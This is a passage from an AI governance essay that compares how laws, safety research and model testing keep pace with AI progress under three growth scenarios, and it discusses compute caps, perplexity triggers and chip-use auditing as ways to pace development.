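Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous once effective compute has grown 4,096-fold, which is 12 doublings or six fourfold increases. In the steady case, effective compute grows fourfold a year. That is slightly slower than it would grow from better chips and software alone if spending stopped rising, using the slowest estimate of software progress. In the second case, it grows fiftyfold a year, close to the present pace on the middle estimate. The fast economy is a hypothetical case in which AI does most work and also speeds up its own development.

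| | Steady growth | Fast compute, slow economy | Fast economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy doubles every** | 22 years | 22 years | 1 year |
| **Effective compute rises fourfold every** | 12 months | 4.3 months | 2 months |
| **Speed of the research AI can help with** | today's pace | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast |
| **Danger arrives after** | 6 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| **Law** | 3 years early | about 10 months late | 2 years late |
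| **Research** | 1 year early | 4 months early | 10 weeks late |
| **Tests** | 9 months between rounds | 5 weeks between rounds | rounds overlap from month 4 |
| **First part to fail** | none | law | tests |

With steady growth, everything is ready in time. With fast compute and a slow economy, only the law is late. In that case the research takes 1.8 years, because AI does four years' work in about ten months but can't shorten the fixed year. In the fast economy, the first round of tests begins in month two and should end in month five, but the second is due in month four. The testers therefore fall behind eight months before the law and the research miss their deadline.

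The danger is 12 effective-compute doublings away in every case. It is 0.27 economic doublings away with steady growth, 0.1 with fast compute and a slow economy, and 1 in the fast economy. A planner who counted economic doublings would think the fast economy left the most time, although it leaves the least.

Some of these results depend on the chosen numbers. If AI only doubled the speed of the research it can help with, the programme would take three years and, in the second case, finish as late as the law. The programme finishes in time only if AI makes that part of the research at least 3.6 times as fast. If danger required nine fourfold rises instead of six, the law would be ready about two months early. But the tests in the fast economy would still fall behind in month four, because that depends on how quickly effective compute grows, not on how far away the danger is.

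More testers might shorten each round of testing, but some problems take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes testing a new model for at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90, before a company can use it internally for anything else. annawang expects faults involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents to be harder to find in short tests. If so, rounds will get longer as models improve, while faster progress leaves less time between new models.

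The planner could instead bar companies from training a model past the next fourfold level until testers have finished with the previous one. In the fast economy, the levels would then come three months apart after the first, and danger would arrive after 17 months instead of 12. The research would finish about 11 weeks early, but the law would still be 19 months late.

That rule has to limit effective compute. If it only delayed training, companies could save up better algorithms during the wait and then jump several levels at once. The rule also needs someone to estimate algorithmic efficiency reliably, which was the weak point of the companies' early policies.

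### What to start, what to leave and what to trigger

The three units give a planner different advice about when to act.

| Unit | Start early | Leave until later | Tie to a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calendar years** | Laws, treaties, long studies and training for inspectors | Technical details that officials can revise quickly | Emergency powers, once a law has created them |
| **Compute doublings** | Ways to measure compute and efficiency, and tests for the next few levels | Routine searches for fixes that better AI will do faster | New tests, and a halt if a model fails them |
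| **Economic doublings** | Savings and stronger general institutions | Work on problems that only a much larger economy would create | Support for people who lose their jobs, and limits on mass-produced robot weapons |

In the example, the five-year research programme has to start first if growth is steady, but the law has to start first in the other two cases. With fast compute and a slow economy, legislators would need to have started about ten months ago, so now they could only shorten the process or do part of the job. They might pass a short law that lets an agency halt training, and define an acceptable safety test later. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants advocates to concentrate on plans that could bring a pause or strong limits within 6 to 12 months. He suggests lobbying AI companies and the California state government, because he doubts that most current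 plans would produce results so soon.

Starting the fixed year of research early also helps. If the team can run it alongside the other work, the whole programme takes one year in the fast economy instead of 1.2 and finishes just as the danger arrives. Starting three months before the economy speeds up would leave a small margin even if the fixed work had to come first.

Compute may also do more for safety if it is used early, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk for the whole of the remaining period. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and capabilities research. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly near the start, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the more dangerous version of the model and from 25% to 14% in the milder one. The 75% and 25% starting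 figures are assumptions, so the result is better evidence about when to use compute for safety than about how much the risk would fall.

Others would save more of the effort for later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests that extra time for alignment research may be most valuable when AI is close to having dangerous abilities, because researchers can then study something near the real problem and get the most help from AI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the arguments against slowing down now, a stronger proposal to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop to do the safety work.

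That approach works only if somebody can tell how close the dangerous level is and can stop. At fiftyfold growth, a company that misjudged that level by a factor of four would be wrong by 4.3 months, which is longer than a full round of tests in the example. In the fast economy, the same mistake would be an error of two months. Researchers can wait to run experiments on future models until those models exist, but the means of stopping has to be ready beforehand.

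Triggers let a planner prepare a response now and use it only if needed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that policymakers decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into safety research, protection for society or new uses of AI. Before any threshold is crossed, IFP favours measures that would be useful even if companies never automate AI research, such as whistleblower protections and public reports on automation.

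OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a trigger based on perplexity rather than dates or compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree not to let their models go below a certain perplexity, or beyond limits on other measures, until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this useful but weaker than other limits, partly because companies could game it. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, which would raise its perplexity.

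Compute limits also need honest reporting. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the detailed version of the proposal for a cap, would have companies record what every chip does and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. Building this system takes calendar time, so it belongs with the early work, even though the limit it enforces would be set in compute.

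An early trigger is also of little use if the response is slow. If tests run every 4.3 months showed that a model was dangerous, and the response were a new law that took three years to apply, effective compute would quadruple eight more times before then. Jurkovic suggests lobbying the federal government for a pause only after a much worse AI incident than any so far. That is a reasonable trigger for political effort, but it would save time only if officials already had a draft order, the authority to issue it and a way to check that companies obeyed.
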